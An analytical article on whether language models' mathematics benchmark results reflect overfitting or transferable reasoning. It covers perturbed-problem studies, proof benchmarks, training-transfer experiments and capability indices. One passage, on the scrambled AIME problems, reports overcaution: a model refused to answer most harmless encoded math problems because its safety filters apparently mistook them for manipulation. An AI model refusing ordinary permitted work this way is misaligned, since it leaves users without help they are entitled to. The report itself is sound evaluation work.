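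In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main test with 20 of the open-weight models, taking into account that the 50 versions of a problem are not independent. Only eight models had a statistically significant change in score. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained half of the remaining cases. In five of the eight models, the effect lost significance under all four alternative prompts. The other 12 models may still have had small drops, because a test based on 100 templates can easily miss a difference of a few points.

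In 2026, a LessWrong post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, repeated the irrelevant-details test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. At first, scores fell about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o had dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the added details as irrelevant. On the problems with those details, scores fell by at most two points, and no drop was statistically significant.

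The drop disappeared for GPT-4o too, so progress since 2024 can't be the main explanation. Many of the added details were ambiguous, and a model that subtracts five small kiwis may be making a reasonable guess about why someone mentioned them. But a language model chose which details were "truly irrelevant", and it may have kept the ones that language models find easy to ignore. That model kept 12% of the problems and a second model kept 36%, which shows how subjective the judgement is, although the drop also disappeared with the second selection. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) suggests a better check would be to give people the problems that models get wrong.

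#### When the old method no longer works

Changing the numbers in a problem usually leaves the solution method intact. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students made small changes to 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. They wrote two new versions of each problem, one that the original method still solves and one that requires a different method.

One of the original problems has ten people at a round table, three of whom are chosen at random. The chance that the three sit next to each other is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and both the first and third speakers must sit next to the second. There are ten choices for the second speaker and two ways to order the neighbours, so the chance is 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten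 failures, it treated the problem as the original one.

| Model | Original problems | Same method | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The best models handled changed numbers well but lost 14 to 16 points when the changes required a different method. Huang and colleagues deliberately made these versions harder, so overfitting can't explain the whole loss. They read 20 of o1-mini's failures and estimated that 40% came from reusing something from the original problem. If that share holds for all its failures on the hard versions, such reuse would account for about nine of the 16 points o1-mini lost. This figure is very rough because it is based on only 20 cases.

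An older model, MetaMath-13B, is a clear case of memorisation. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set, but only 7.3% of the versions with small changes. On problems from the test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the changed versions. Developers are supposed to train on the training set, so nothing had leaked, but most of what the model learned there did not help it solve nearly identical problems.

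#### Scrambled problems in 2026

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, changed only how the text of 2024 and 2025 AIME problems looked and kept the mathematics the same. For example, they reversed the letters of every word, wrote the text in a zigzag or mixed two problems word by word. Each prompt that needed decoding explained how to decode it.

Across 13 such changes, GPT-5.4's average score fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, mostly because the model refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. The five open-weight models' scores fell by up to 54%.

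The paper concludes that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfit to normal text. But the models also had to decode the altered text, which is hard for a model that reads tokens instead of letters. They handled changed words fairly well and did worst when the text was broken into single characters. Answers longer than 32,000 tokens also counted as wrong, which penalises a model that needs many tokens to decode the problem.

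A second experiment avoids this difficulty. The models had to solve several ordinary problems in one response, and only the last was scored. All the open-weight models did worse on that last problem than when they got it alone. Their reasoning was therefore less reliable even with normal text, although the drop may reflect trouble with long responses more than overfitting to a format.

### From final answers to proofs

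The model that leads on final answers usually also leads on proofs. GPT-5.4 came first on both in IMProofBench, and GPT-6 Astra has the highest Tier 4 score and solved seven of ten problems in First Proof's third batch. The scores themselves carry over much less well than the rankings. Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of Tier 4 but none of the 68 Erdős problems. Garre and colleagues note that the models they tested, or close variants, scored almost 100% on the AIME, yet all of them scored below 10% on Riemann-Bench.

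A model can do well on one test and poorly on a harder one without having overfitted to the first, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. Suppose model A gets each step of a proof right 98% of the time and model B 95% of the time. On problems with ten steps, A succeeds in 82% of attempts and B in 60%. On proofs with 100 steps, A succeeds in 13% and B in only 0.6%.

This could explain why the open-weight Kimi K3, run in the Humanize harness, did so badly in First Proof. *AutoformBench* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with eight other models on 341 tasks in writing textbook mathematics in Lean. On the 57 tasks from five of the textbooks, on subjects including algebraic geometry and algebraic topology, Astra solved 43. Claude Opus 5 solved 28, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 21, Kimi K3 20, Claude Opus 4.8 19 and Claude Sonnet 5 17. The open-weight models were far behind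 Astra, but so were most of the closed ones.

#### Unfamiliar definitions

Overfitting is easier to detect when both tests contain the same mathematics. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 150 exercises from Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*. In the Lean version of the book, Tao builds many concepts from scratch instead of using the definitions in Mathlib. GPT-5.1 translated every exercise into Mathlib's definitions, and experts checked the translations and corrected 33 of them. Each specialised prover had 128 attempts per exercise, and each general model had eight.

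| Model | Solved with Mathlib's definitions | Solved with Tao's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B (specialised) | 109 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (specialised) | 104 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 105 | 71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 69 |

The specialised provers lost an average of 26 percentage points and the three general models lost 17. This matters for research, where mathematicians often introduce definitions that no library contains yet. But part of the loss comes from extra difficulty. Mathlib has thousands of ready-made lemmas about its own definitions, whereas with Tao's definitions the models received only the code needed to state each exercise, which could leave out lemmas useful for proving it.

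DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, solved eight more exercises than GPT-5.1 in the familiar version and seven fewer in the unfamiliar one. Extra difficulty alone would not easily explain this reversal. Overfitting should produce a reversal like this, though leads this small could be due to chance. The same comparison would help explain First Proof's result. If Kimi K3 does worse on proofs than an older closed model with the same final-answer score, difficulty alone is not a sufficient explanation.

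Difficulty can sometimes explain very low scores. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests models in obscure programming languages, argues that even extremely hard problems don't push the best models' scores below 10% across a whole benchmark. But one of its own examples is an AI system that tried 700 problems listed as open in Bloom's Erdős database and dealt with 13, or less than 2%, eight of them by finding existing solutions. Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős is another counterexample.

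### Does training on mathematics help with other tasks?

To find out whether mathematics training improves other abilities, researchers have to train copies of the same model and test them on other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers. They trained another by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate correct worked solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B.

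| Task | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Science questions | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

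Reinforcement learning and imitation both made the model much better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised every other score, but imitation made the model much worse at following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

One possible reason is that the imitation model had learned to think aloud as if it were solving a mathematics problem, even when writing a short email. Huan and colleagues asked both models for an email to a boss about quitting. Reinforcement learning had noticeably changed the model's preference for only 14 tokens in its response, compared with 158 for imitation training, including many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

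The benefits of reinforcement learning are smaller than the published summary suggests. Huan and colleagues report an average of 60.0% on science, programming, planning and medical questions, but their four scores average 51.0%. Planning accounts for about two thirds of the total gain on these tests. The untrained model scored 10.7% on planning and both trained copies scored well over 60%, so the untrained model may have failed mainly because it didn't give its answers in the expected form. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning added an average of 9.5 points, compared with 26 in mathematics.

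The planning score also largely determines the Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies the result by 100. The copy trained with reinforcement learning has an index of 79.6. Its planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%, far more than on any other test. Without the planning test, its index would be about 15.

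Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere, though gains carried over better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in the rest. Because these models also differed in their data and base models, the experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base is better evidence that the training method matters. That experiment doesn't show that training on mathematics is especially useful, because the researchers didn't train a copy on another subject, such as programming or law, for comparison.

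### What a common index can show

Models that do well in mathematics tend to do well on other benchmarks too. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes use of this by combining many benchmarks into one number. A standard way to build such an index is to give each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and to choose the values that best fit the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

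A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Putting ability and difficulty on the same scale lets researchers compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. A saturated benchmark does little to distort the comparison because harder ones still separate the best models.

A single score summarizes a model's ability well if models mostly fail on the same tasks, and they often do. In *AutoformBench*, 129 of the 341 tasks were solved by all nine models, and 59 were solved by none. If each model had solved 60% of the tasks independently of the others, all nine would have solved only three or four tasks in common, and every task would probably have been solved by at least one model.

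A high correlation doesn't show that mathematics training causes general ability. Companies usually train each new model with more computing power and more data of every kind. Suppose a company doubles both its mathematics data and its programming data, and both scores rise by 20 points. The scores will correlate perfectly even if the mathematics data did nothing for programming. An index that includes mathematics benchmarks will also correlate with mathematics scores because those scores are part of the index.

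The correlation is less useful for choosing between the best models of the same period. Almost any two benchmarks rank the newest models above the oldest when the comparison spans several years, but the order of recent models can differ a lot. On IMProofBench, GPT-5.4 wrote the most complete proofs, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On *AutoLab* (2026), which contains 36 long research and engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 came first by a wide margin, Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, and GPT-5.4 ranked below both. Someone who had used the IMProofBench results to choose among these three models for AutoLab's tasks would have picked the weakest, though with only three models an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in six.

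### Longer and less mathematical work

AutoLab also gives some idea of why a good problem solver can be a poor researcher. Its tasks reward repeated improvement, such as making a program run faster. In one task, all models started with a program that took about 750 milliseconds to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 cut this to between 50 and 80 milliseconds but could not reduce it further.

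Claude Opus 4.6 typically worked for 57 steps on a task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for only 12. Part of Claude's lead may therefore come from persistence, which a mathematics benchmark with one final answer per problem hardly measures. Persistence might be easier to train than mathematical insight, so the ranking could change quickly.

Even AutoLab's tasks are easier for AI systems than most research, because they are scored automatically. A researcher has to decide what to measure, and often learns only months later whether an idea was any good.

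Astra, the best model at mathematics, has a much smaller lead in materials science. *FrontierMat* (2026) tests models on research and development problems about materials. Astra scored 53.7%, the highest result of any general-purpose model, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 47.6%, a statistically significant difference. But a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 rose from 36.7% to 55.4% after training on materials science, which is about the same as Astra's score.

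A model can score high in mathematics and still fail at simple visual problems. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 visual problems, some of which involve counting the regions or connected shapes in a picture. People solved 96.1% of them on average. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. On Tier 4, GPT-5.5 had scored 73% and Claude Fable 5 had scored 88%. A mathematician who can calculate how many regions 1,000 points produce can also count the regions in a simple drawing, but GPT-5.5 got only two of the five region-counting problems right.

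### An early sign of general reasoning, or a special case?

One view is that abilities models show in mathematics will later appear in other fields. A long proof requires a model to keep track of many conditions, notice when an approach fails and find another one. Scientists, engineers and lawyers need the same skills. Huan and colleagues found that a model improved on tasks outside mathematics even though it received no rewards for them, which supports this view. Astra's lead among general-purpose models in materials science also supports it.

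The opposing view is that mathematics is unusually suited to machines because its results can be checked. Huan and colleagues themselves point out that mathematics problems are well-posed, with unambiguous answers, while most everyday uses of language models also require common sense and skill with language. A model can attempt a proof a thousand times and use Lean to discard the 999 attempts that fail, but a doctor who asks a model for a treatment plan has no program that can pick out the right one. The small materials model supports this view, since it needed training in its own field to catch up.

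The results so far fit a weaker version of the first view. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improves performance on other work about a third as much as it improves mathematics, if the Qwen3 experiment is typical and the planning test is left out. That experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 47,000 problems, and the transfer could be larger or smaller in models like Astra. The image problems show that transfer can also be close to zero.

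Epoch AI calls results such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, but even these discoveries are weak evidence of how well AI would do in biology or economics.

If AI does well at mathematics because solutions can be checked, it will also improve at other work that is easy to check. Developers can test programs, simulate computer chips and measure how fast software runs, so they can train models on these tasks directly, without relying on transfer from mathematics. Progress should be slowest where it takes a lot of time or effort to tell whether a result is good, as in a five-year clinical trial. A higher FrontierMath score would be weak evidence of faster progress in that kind of work.
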